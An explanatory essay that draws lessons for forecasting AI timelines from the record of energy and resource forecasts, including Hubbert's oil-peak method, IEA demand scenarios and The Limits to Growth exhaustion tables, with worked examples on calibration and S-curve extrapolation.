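# What energy and resource forecasts teach about forecasting AI

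## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is most useful as a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts. Most long-range forecasts are for dates still in the future, so nobody can yet say how accurate they are.

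Energy forecasters have published predictions of oil production, electricity demand, reactor construction and solar panel prices since the 1950s. For many of these predictions the target year has passed, so we can compare them with what happened and ask what went wrong. This makes energy forecasts useful to study before AI forecasts, for which most outcomes are not yet known.

### The event and the quantities behind it

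An AI timeline means little until its author names the event being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, separates three dates that people often run together: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The wording of the question also matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

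In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast includes the event, date, probability and condition that a reader needs.

Forecasters base AI timelines on current measurements of training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons, and on expert opinion from surveys and prediction markets. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the leading models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A benchmark score is the number of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. Scores are easy to compare, but they stop being informative once models approach full marks, which on some recent tests took only months. The time horizon, a measure with no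 fixed maximum, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts its recent doubling time at about 3.6 months.

None of these quantities is the event itself, so a forecaster must also estimate how the quantity relates to the event, and that estimate is often the weakest part of the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their first model used time horizons to estimate the computing power needed for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers. They concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does. Equal proportional increases in time horizon also aren't equally difficult.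 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Energy quantities are plainer, such as barrels, kilowatt-hours and dollars per watt. They also behave very differently from one another. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three long price records. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no trend. The cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. The price of solar modules per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecaster in 1960 had no obvious way to tell which technology would follow which path.

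Oil and mineral forecasts need to distinguish reserves, which companies can extract profitably with present technology, from resources, which also include deposits that might become extractable. A higher price or a better drill can enlarge reserves without changing what lies underground, so a forecast that treats reserves as the whole stock will predict exhaustion too early.

### Points, ranges and track records

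A point forecast is a single value or date. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the median guess as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The median is the point forecast, and the range from about 15 to 40 hours is a 60% prediction interval.

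By March, Cotra thought the guess was much too low and expected a horizon of more than 100 hours. A model released in February had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even current horizons were uncertain. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but on a new and harder set of tasks, so that figure settles neither forecast. Scoring a forecast requires the same test when it is made and when it is checked, and AI researchers keep having to replace their tests.

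Intervals also tend to be too narrow. The basic reason, according to *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), is that a model usually fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new data. An analyst who bases the interval's width on the past fit will therefore underestimate future errors.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome. Checking this takes many cases, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss three or more of ten independent intervals about 7% of the time. The same caution applies to a single surprise. In August 2026, the most bullish of the model-based forecasts by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, they inferred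 from METR's estimates that the factor was 1.7. Events with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 tries, so this is evidence against the model but doesn't refute it.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, since someone who always answers with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards confidence when the forecast is right. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

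To avoid waiting decades for results, researchers also run hindcasts. They apply a method to data up to a past date and forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, pooling the errors to learn how far off the method tends to be for each number of years ahead. A hindcast is slightly easier than a real test because the analyst can choose only among technologies that lasted long enough to leave a price series.

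Some short-range AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) were further off than AI experts. This record covers only one period of unusually fast progress, and it cannot establish how accurately the same people forecast over twenty years.

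A conditional projection differs from a forecast because it works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, without asserting that they will. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects time horizons on the assumption that computing power grows along a path that OpenAI had projected. In its model, AI reaches month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest. If computing power takes another path, that doesn't make the projection wrong. The distinction is fair, but it is also a convenient excuse when a projection misses. For years, the International Energy Agency's conditional projections for solar power, which readers took for forecasts, ran far below what developers went on to install.

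### Three ways to make a forecast

Curve extrapolation means fitting a mathematical curve to past data and extending it. Work on technology costs often uses two such curves. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, while Wright's law holds that it does so each time cumulative production doubles. The two give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, but they diverge when production stalls. Extrapolation is easy to do and to check, since anyone with the data can repeat it. But Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and which one is suitable may not be clear from the data.

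Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probability judgements from specialists. RAND proposed an early relative, the Delphi method, in the 1950s to forecast the effect of technology on warfare. In this method, a panel answers questionnaires, aiming for a well-informed consensus. Experts can take account of a new design or a pending law that does not yet show up in the data. But they can also share blind spots, follow one another or have money at stake. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Adding experts helps less if they all rely on the same evidence. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that combining forecasts works best when their errors are not highly correlated.

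A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. Planners use scenarios to test whether a strategy would survive adverse events, including ones they think unlikely. A scenario without a probability cannot be scored for calibration, but any numbers in it can still be compared with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that they had helped write. They found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

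### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out the same way, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. An exponential grows at the rate *k* × *y*, where *y* is the current value and *k* is a constant. A logistic curve grows at the rate *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the two rates are almost the same.

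Both curves in the table start at 1 and have the same *k*, chosen so that the exponential doubles each period. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall of the S-curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 56% |
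| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 72% |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 84% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 91% |

Through period 3, the gap is no larger than an ordinary measurement error. The inflection point, where the S-curve starts slowing down, comes between periods 6 and 7, at half the ceiling. A forecaster at period 4 on the S-curve who extended the average growth so far (93% per period) would predict about 720 for period 10, which is eight times too high.

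Knowing that a ceiling exists is not enough to forecast well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. Raising the ceiling in the example from 100 to 1,000 moves the value at period 3 only from 7.5 to 7.9, but it moves the value at period 10 from 91 to 506. With noisy data, early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In the original example, a fit of this kind at period 4 would put the ceiling at about 28 instead of 100. M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast of an American oil peak and many later forecasts of a world peak use curves of this family.

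The problem is worse for S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that for these curves, even unlimited and perfect data from the early phase cannot distinguish one ceiling from another. Every exponential must end, but a forecaster can't predict when from that fact alone. Knowledge from outside the series helps, such as the fact that an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are.

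### Wrong level, wrong growth rate, wrong shape

Forecasts of growing quantities go wrong in three basic ways, and each produces a different pattern in the yearly ratio of forecast to outcome.

A level error comes from a bad starting value. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, a forecast that starts at 2 and doubles at the same rate will always be too high by a factor of two, and every date it predicts will be one period early.

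An error in a forecast growth rate compounds. If the forecast is 80% growth per period and actual growth is 100%, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.1 after one period, 2.9 after ten and 8.2 after twenty. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the forecast and the actual value widens by the same amount each period.

A forecaster makes a shape error by choosing the wrong kind of curve, such as an exponential for something that levels off or an S-curve for something that keeps growing. The forecast may be close for years and then fail badly. In the table, a 7% gap at period 3 grows to a factor of eleven by period 10. A shape error can look like a growth-rate error in a short record, because both begin as a slight drift.

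METR's data show why it is useful to separate a quantity's level from its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. For a quantity that grows by 2% a year, as electricity demand might in a rich country, it amounts to 42 years of growth. An error in level that would ruin an energy forecast may therefore barely change an AI timeline, while a small error in the growth rate or the shape of the curve can change it a lot.

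## Hubbert's oil peak and its successors

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that American oil production, which had been growing for most of a century, would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production did peak in 1970 and fell for 38 years, but then it climbed past its old record. Hubbert's method was therefore famously right about the peak but very wrong about production decades later.

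### A curve with a fixed area

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) began by noting that American crude oil output had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would bring it to about 100 billion, which no finite deposit could sustain for long. The problem was to work out when exponential growth would end.

Production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly oil production against time, the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced, which can't exceed what was in the ground. Anyone who knows how much oil can ultimately be recovered can therefore rule out any curve with a larger area under it.

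Hubbert drew the curves by hand on a grid where each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. For a total of 150 billion barrels, the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles, and the country had already used a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead, but old fields decline slowly, and that decline would take up much of the remaining area. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked much later than 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, as much as eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, delayed the peak only until about 1970.

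Hubbert's estimate of 150 billion barrels was close to other expert estimates of the time. L. G. Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had put the total for the American land area at 110 billion. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods were improving, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. An independent estimate by the geologist Wallace Pratt implied about 144 billion.

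### A formula for the peak date

The 1956 curves were not logistic. Richard Duncan pointed out in a letter, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)* (2005), that the American curve is not symmetric about its peak, as the yearly output of a logistic process would be. Hubbert adopted the logistic equation later, and it makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *Q* be all the oil produced so far, *U* the ultimate total, *k* the early growth rate and *P* the yearly production. Then:

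*P* = *kQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*)

Cumulative production *Q* follows an S-curve with *U* as its ceiling, and yearly production follows a bell curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point, when *Q* is half of *U*.

To find the date, compare the oil still to come with the oil already produced. Their ratio is (*U* − *Q*)/*Q*, or *U*/*Q* − 1. On a logistic curve this ratio shrinks at the constant rate *k*, and it reaches 1 at the peak. The time that takes is the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by *k*, so if *t* is today's date:

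peak date = *t* + ln(*U*/*Q* − 1)/*k*

Hubbert gives cumulative American production, *Q*, as 52.5 billion barrels on 1 January 1956. A growth rate, *k*, of 7% a year is reasonable, although that was the rate for the whole world and American output had grown by 7.9% a year up to 1930. Putting the 1955 American output of 2.42 billion barrels into the production equation, with *U* at 150 billion, gives a *k* of about 7.1%. *U*/*Q* − 1 is 1.86, and dividing its natural logarithm, 0.62, by 0.07 gives 8.8 years, which puts the peak in late 1964.

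The table repeats this for two larger totals and adds the output the equation gives for later years. In 1956, the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels a reasonable estimate.

| Ultimate total (billion barrels) | Peak date | Output at peak (billion barrels a year) | Output in 2008 | Output in 2019 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | late 1964 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 200 | late 1970 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
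| 300 | early 1978 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| *What happened* | *1970* | *3.5* | *1.8* | *4.5* |

Doubling the total *U* from 150 to 300 billion barrels delays the peak by only 13 years, because the peak date depends on *U* only through a logarithm. Production long after the peak is far more sensitive to the total. It is roughly proportional to *U* × (*U*/*Q* − 1), which grows faster than the square of *U*, so doubling the total makes the figure for 2019 almost five times as large. A forecaster who badly underestimates the resource can still get the peak date nearly right but will greatly underestimate production in the decades that follow.

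The date when an exponentially growing quantity will reach a threshold also depends on the logarithm of that threshold. If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the compute that some ability requires moves the predicted date by only 1.3 to 1.7 years, provided the growth continues. Such dates are therefore fairly robust to errors in the threshold, which also means that a correct date is weak evidence that the forecaster had the right threshold.

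### The record from 1970 to 2019

The outcomes in the table come from Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, a hostile but detailed account. Output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970, within the range Hubbert had given, and fell to 1.8 billion in 2008. It then recovered, passed the old record in 2018 with 4.0 billion barrels and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. That was more than 13 times the level on the curve Hubbert thought most likely, and more than six times the level on the curve for 200 billion barrels. (The hand-drawn curves fall more gently than the logistic ones, so these ratios are smaller than the table implies.)

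Deming says the decline up to 2008 agreed with the forecast. Output did fall, but more slowly than Hubbert predicted. He wrote that it must fall after the peak about as fast as it had risen, but it fell by only about 1.7% a year. By 2008, before output began to rise again, it was already twice what the logistic equation gives for a total of 200 billion barrels. Alaska accounts for part of the difference, since the forecast covered only the 48 contiguous states. Hubbert had also said that better recovery methods would probably slow the decline.

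Production recovered because companies learned to extract oil from shale. They drilled sideways through the dense rock and cracked it with high-pressure fluid, a technique called hydraulic fracturing, so that the oil could flow out. From 2008 to 2019, production doubled about every eight years, slightly faster than during the industry's early boom. Hubbert had made a shape error, because he predicted one peak and production had two. For 38 years, he seemed only to have predicted a somewhat steeper decline than the real one.

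Hubbert's critics had a better idea of how much oil the United States would eventually produce. In 1957 the economist Richard Gonzalez argued that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and cited the Interior Department's 300 billion. By the end of 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels. But putting 300 billion into the peak-date formula gives a peak in 1978 that is far higher than the real one, so the more realistic total would have produced a worse forecast of the peak. The 239 billion includes Alaskan and shale oil, so we can't use it to judge how close 200 billion was for the kind of oil Hubbert was counting.

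After 1970 many people took Hubbert's correct date for the peak as proof of his whole theory. The queues at American petrol stations during the Arab oil embargo of 1973 seemed to confirm it, although that shortage had a political cause. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told the country that oil and gas were "simply running out". His administration pressured Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey and Hubbert's main opponent, into resigning. McKelvey had argued since the 1950s that ingenuity could enlarge resources to an unpredictable extent. In hindsight he was right about the resource, but someone comparing the two men's records in 1977 would reasonably have preferred Hubbert.

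### The two peaks of Illinois

Hubbert's own paper describes oil production in Illinois, where a single curve fitted to the data up to 1936 would have wrongly shown an industry near its end. Oil companies began finding oil there around 1905, using the rocks at the surface to choose where to drill. Glacial debris covers nearly the whole state, so within about five years they had found most of what this method could find, and output declined for the next 25 years. In 1937 they began using the seismograph, which maps buried rock layers by recording vibrations sent through the ground. Production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first.

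Hubbert used the area method to predict a third cycle of oil production in Illinois, because about four billion barrels seemed recoverable in the state and companies had extracted less than half. He also wrote that a production curve may pass through "one or several maxima" before it returns to zero. The recoverable total limits the area under the curve but not the number of peaks. Nevertheless, Hubbert gave the national curve only one peak.

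A country's oil output is the sum of its regions' output, so local booms at different times partly cancel out. But this depends on the booms having local causes. Hydraulic fracturing opened up dense rock in several states within a few years, so the booms added up. Hubbert had used Ohio as the model of a smooth decline after a peak in the 1890s, but in 2019 the state produced more than 27 million barrels, exceeding that peak.

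The history of the estimates was another warning. At a United Nations conference in 1949, the geologist A. I. Levorsen said that estimates of undiscovered oil reflect the technology and ideas of their time and would keep growing. Hubbert conceded that past estimates had usually been too low, often grossly so, but thought that new surveys of the world's sedimentary rocks were more trustworthy. Weeks had made such a survey and put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels, but by 1956 Hubbert had to raise that figure to 375 billion. Allowing an extra 50 billion barrels for the United States was a sensible check, but this history justified a much wider range.

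Deming gives a political explanation for the error, but politics explains little about Hubbert's figure of 150 billion barrels. In the 1930s Hubbert helped to found Technocracy, a movement that wanted technical experts to run the economy in place of markets. He wrote its study manual, which set out an authoritarian plan and already included a bell-shaped curve for minerals. Deming calls the plan totalitarian and argues that ideology biased Hubbert towards expecting scarcity. However, Hubbert based the figure on government surveys and the work of an oil-company geologist, and Pratt's estimate nearly matched it.

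In a large part of the 1956 paper, Hubbert argues that uranium could supply an industrial civilisation after fossil fuels, so the paper was not a prophecy of collapse either. Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credits him with seminal papers in several fields of geoscience, and Deming also calls him a great scientist. The paper's definitions offer a more ordinary explanation for the forecast's error. Its totals covered only oil that companies could extract by methods already in use, which then left about two-thirds of the oil underground. This is again the difference between reserves and resources, and forecasters of mineral exhaustion made the same mistake on a larger scale.

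### Predicting a world peak

Hubbert assumed that the world would ultimately produce 1,250 billion barrels of oil. His curve peaks around 2000, but only because he assumed that output would reach a maximum of about two and a half times its 1956 level. A lower maximum would have meant a later peak. The world had used a much smaller share of its oil than the United States had, so he had more freedom in drawing the world curve.

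Others made their own forecasts, and Hubbert revised his.

| Forecaster | When | Predicted world peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1956 | about 2000 |
| Hubbert | early 1970s | as early as the mid-1990s |
| President Carter | 1977 | about 1983–85 |
| US Energy Information Administration | late 1970s | about 2010, with a range of 1995–2035 |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère | 1998 | shortly after 2000 |
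| Kenneth Deffeyes | 2005 | late 2005 |

Campbell and Laherrère, two oil industry veterans, published their forecast of the oil peak in *Scientific American* and expected an irreversible decline after it. Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the peak, partly as a joke.

Deffeyes popularised a method that seems to avoid the need for a geological estimate. If production follows a logistic curve, then *P*/*Q* = *k* − (*k*/*U*)*Q*, where *P* is annual production, *Q* is cumulative production, *U* is the ultimate total and *k* is a constant. Plotting *P*/*Q* against *Q* then gives a straight line that slopes down to zero at *U*, so the analyst can estimate *U* by extending the line. The method is circular, because the line stays straight only if no new source of oil changes the total. A line drawn for a US total of 200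 billion barrels would predict zero production at that point, but the country passed that total and later set a new production record.

World crude output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, according to Deming. Every date in the table was too early, including the Energy Information Administration's central estimate of 2010, but the agency's 40-year range may still contain the peak. That range was the only entry that gave readers a fair idea of how little anyone knew, though it looks uselessly wide next to a forecast of late 2005.

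### Did conventional oil peak?

Defenders of these forecasts reply that conventional oil did peak. *M. King Hubbert and the future of peak oil* (2016), Resilience's favourable review of Mason Inman's biography of Hubbert, cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, as dating that peak to 2006. The review attributes all growth in production since then to unconventional sources, such as American shale and Canadian tar sands, which Hubbert's models left out. By this account, Deffeyes was off by a year at most, and Campbell and Laherrère by only a few years.

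This defence has some merit. Hubbert counted unconventional oil separately in 1956, with 1,000 billion barrels for American oil shale and perhaps 800 billion for the world's tar deposits, so nobody invented the exclusion later to rescue the forecast. But the oil that took American output past its 1970 record was ordinary liquid crude in rock too dense for older wells to drain. It didn't come from tar or from what Hubbert called oil shale, a rock that producers must heat to obtain oil. Hubbert's total left out this crude only because the methods of 1956 could not extract it. If "conventional" means only what methods existing at the time of the forecast can produce, the forecast excludes any oil that later inventions make available and can hardly fail.

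Hubbert's defenders also disagree about what he assumed. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* describes the forecast as conditional on the technology and rate of discovery of the time. If so, shale cannot refute it. Resilience maintains that he accounted for technological progress. Hubbert's paper partly supports both views. Its totals assume existing methods, but Hubbert then considers better ones and concludes that they would work too slowly to change the peak date much. He was right about the date but did not consider that better methods might reverse the decline.

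If the distinction between conventional and shale oil is useful, it should help to predict production, but it failed an early test. In 2016 a review in Resilience used it to argue that American production was unlikely to set a new record, because conventional output was shrinking and shale was too sensitive to price. American production set a new record in 2018. The review also suggested that world production might soon start falling, but by 2018 it had not.

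The part of the defence that survives is about cost. Production of cheap, easily flowing oil may well have stopped growing in the 2000s, and users paid high prices between 2011 and 2014. This could have supported a good forecast of rising extraction costs. But Campbell and Laherrère predicted a decline in total supply, and a government that prepared for either rising costs or falling supply would have been poorly prepared for the other.

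Even a smooth, permanent decline doesn't prove that a resource is running out. Deming cites work by the geologist Peter McCabe on Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal whose production followed a nearly symmetrical Hubbert curve. Production fell because customers stopped wanting the coal, and plenty of it is still in the ground.

### From peak supply to peak demand

Most current forecasts of an oil peak are of this second kind. In them, consumption falls because drivers buy electric cars and engines become more efficient. No fixed total constrains the curve, so the forecaster has to predict policies, prices and purchases.

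The IEA's annual outlook uses scenarios that assume different policies. Its Stated Policies Scenario includes firmly developed government plans, even those not yet in force, while its Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). In the 2024 edition, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The 2025 edition restored the Current Policies Scenario, last used in 2019, and in that scenario demand never peaks. The scenario's return followed pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's article *IEA*. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that demand in the scenario rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. OPEC expected 123 million by mid-century.

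According to the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*, oil demand in the 2025 Stated Policies Scenario peaks at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and then declines gradually. By 2035 more than 840 million electric vehicles displace 10 million barrels a day, while aviation and petrochemicals use more. Because these large changes offset each other, total demand stays nearly flat for years, and a small error in any of them can move the date of the peak a long way. In 2035, demand in the scenarios with and without a peak differs by only about 3% or 4%. Hubbert's date moved by about five years when the resource grew by a third, whereas a far smaller change in policy can remove a demand peak altogether.

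The decline of old fields, which Hubbert understood well, still matters when demand levels off. In November 2025 S&P Global reported the IEA's estimate that the world would need new projects equivalent to 25 million barrels a day over the next decade to keep the market balanced.

Then the war on Iran, which began in February 2026, curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. In July the IEA expected world demand to average 103.5 million barrels a day in 2026, about 1% less than the year before, and to rebound in 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*. (The agency's monthly reports include biofuels, unlike its annual outlook, so the 103.5 million is not comparable with the 102 million above.) By November the IEA estimated much larger year-on-year falls of 5 million barrels a day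 in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, and expected a fall of 2.7 million in the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). If first-quarter demand was flat, the average fall for the year would be nearly 3 million barrels a day, almost three times the decline forecast in July.

Evans reports that the main long-range scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 outlook changed little from the year before, but the agency added a separate case in which governments respond to the crisis by reducing their dependence on imported fuel. That response could cut oil demand by more than 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. The cut would be about as large as the gap between last year's peak and no-peak scenarios.

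Natasha Kaneva, head of commodities strategy at the bank JPMorgan, noted in ABC15's *Did the Iran war force peak oil?* (2026) that earlier oil shocks often reduced petrol demand permanently. In November, high prices and electric cars were already slowing the recovery in demand for road fuel. If oil demand never returns to its 2025 level, that year will have been the peak, about five years earlier than in the IEA's main projection. It will take a long time to find out, since American oil production fell for 38 years before rising again.

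## The Limits to Growth and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

Hubbert forecast the output of one fuel at a time, but in 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to work out how long the whole world economy could keep growing. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials, commissioned the study, which became a bestselling book, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). Nordhaus (1992), a Yale economist and one of the book's main critics, later attributed its popularity to worries about population and pollution in developing countries and, after 1973, to rising oil prices and faltering growth in rich ones.

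The forecast in *The Limits to Growth* is vaguer than critics often claim, and its deadline is still decades away. They often cite the book as a failed forecast that oil would run out by 1990. It made no such forecast, although one of its tables makes the mistake easy to understand.

### How World3 works

The team's computer model, World3, simulates population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. About a hundred causal links connect them.

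In World3, two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children too, and more factories produce more output, some of which becomes new factories. Other loops restrain it. If food per person falls, more people die and the population shrinks. As the best ores run out, mines need more capital to extract each tonne, which leaves less for the rest of the economy. The model treats all fuels and metals as a single stock, which in 1970 was large enough to last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

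The "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. Population and industry grow exponentially at first. The resource stock is still at about 95% of its 1900 level in 1970, but then falls quickly. Extraction takes up so much capital that new investment no longer replaces worn-out machinery, and industry collapses. Farms and hospitals depend on industrial products, so they decline too. Population keeps rising for a while, until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. *The Limits to Growth* calls this pattern overshoot and collapse.

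Meadows and colleagues then doubled the resource stock to see whether the result depended on their estimate. The simulation still ended in collapse, this time mainly because of pollution, and a few more years of industrial growth used up most of the extra resources.

### The exhaustion table

The most quoted numbers in *The Limits to Growth* come from a separate table of 19 fuels and minerals. For each one, the table gives the known reserves and the number of years, *s*, that they would last at the current rate of use. The book treats *s* as misleading because use was growing, so it also gives a second figure that allows for growth.

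Suppose that use grows at a constant rate *r*. After *t* years, it is e^(*rt*) times its starting level. Total use over *T* years, measured in multiples of the first year's use, is then (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The reserves run out when this total equals *s*, which gives:

years = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*

*The Limits to Growth* put known petroleum reserves at 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at constant consumption (*s*), and projected that consumption would grow 3.9% a year (*r*). With that growth, the reserves would last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* = ln(2.21)/0.039, or about 20 years. Five times the reserves would raise *s* to 155 years but would last only about 50. The same formula applies to any fixed stock that people use at a growing rate, including the supply of text for training AI models.

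The table below shows some of the book's results, with dates counted from 1970.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Implied date | Implied date with five times the reserves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 1979 | 1999 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 1983 | 2012 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 1988 | 2020 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 1990 | 2020 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 1991 | 2018 |
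| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 1992 | 2019 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 2065 | 2124 |

The dates for the first six resources have all passed, even those that assume five times the reserves, but companies still extract all six. Jancovici notes in a review of *The limits to growth* that oil reserves equalled about 30 years of consumption in 1970 and 40 years in 2000. Consumption also rose over that period, so reserves grew by more than a third even though the world burned more oil than the total reserves of 1970.

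The assumed growth in use was also wrong. Deming's figures for world crude output from 1977 to 2018 imply growth of only about 1.1% a year. Using that rate in the formula shows how the two errors interact.

| Petroleum lifetime from 1970 | Use grows 3.9% a year | Use grows 1.1% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known reserves | 20 years | 27 years |
| Five times known reserves | 50 years | 90 years |

Correcting the growth rate alone adds seven years, multiplying the reserves by five alone adds thirty, and doing both adds seventy. *The Limits to Growth* argued that the exact limits assumed for the earth matter little because exponential growth soon exceeds them. That is true if growth stays fast, and the same goes for Hubbert's peak date, but the size of the stock matters much more when growth slows.

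### Why reserves grow

Known reserves are more like a shop's inventory than a measure of what exists. A mining company gains little by paying to map ore it won't dig up for 50 years, so it explores only until it has enough for its plans. Known reserves can therefore stay at 20 or 30 years' supply for a century. Even Hubbert's estimate of ultimately recoverable oil, which proved too low, included oil nobody had yet found.

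When a material's price rises, companies can afford to mine poorer ore, which turns resources into reserves without any new discovery. They also search in more places and invest in better extraction. Buyers use less of the material or switch to something else, which lowers *r*. The formula holds both *r* and *s* fixed, so it leaves out these responses to scarcity.

Meadows and colleagues knew this. They also described a more detailed model of a resource like chromium, with a 400-year supply at constant use, that included prices, mining technology and substitution. The resource lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more. So the team did account for markets, but the model still began with a known, fixed stock, and its technology eventually failed to keep up with the declining quality of the ore. The two sides disagreed about whether technology does keep up, and the team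 built an answer into the model's assumptions.

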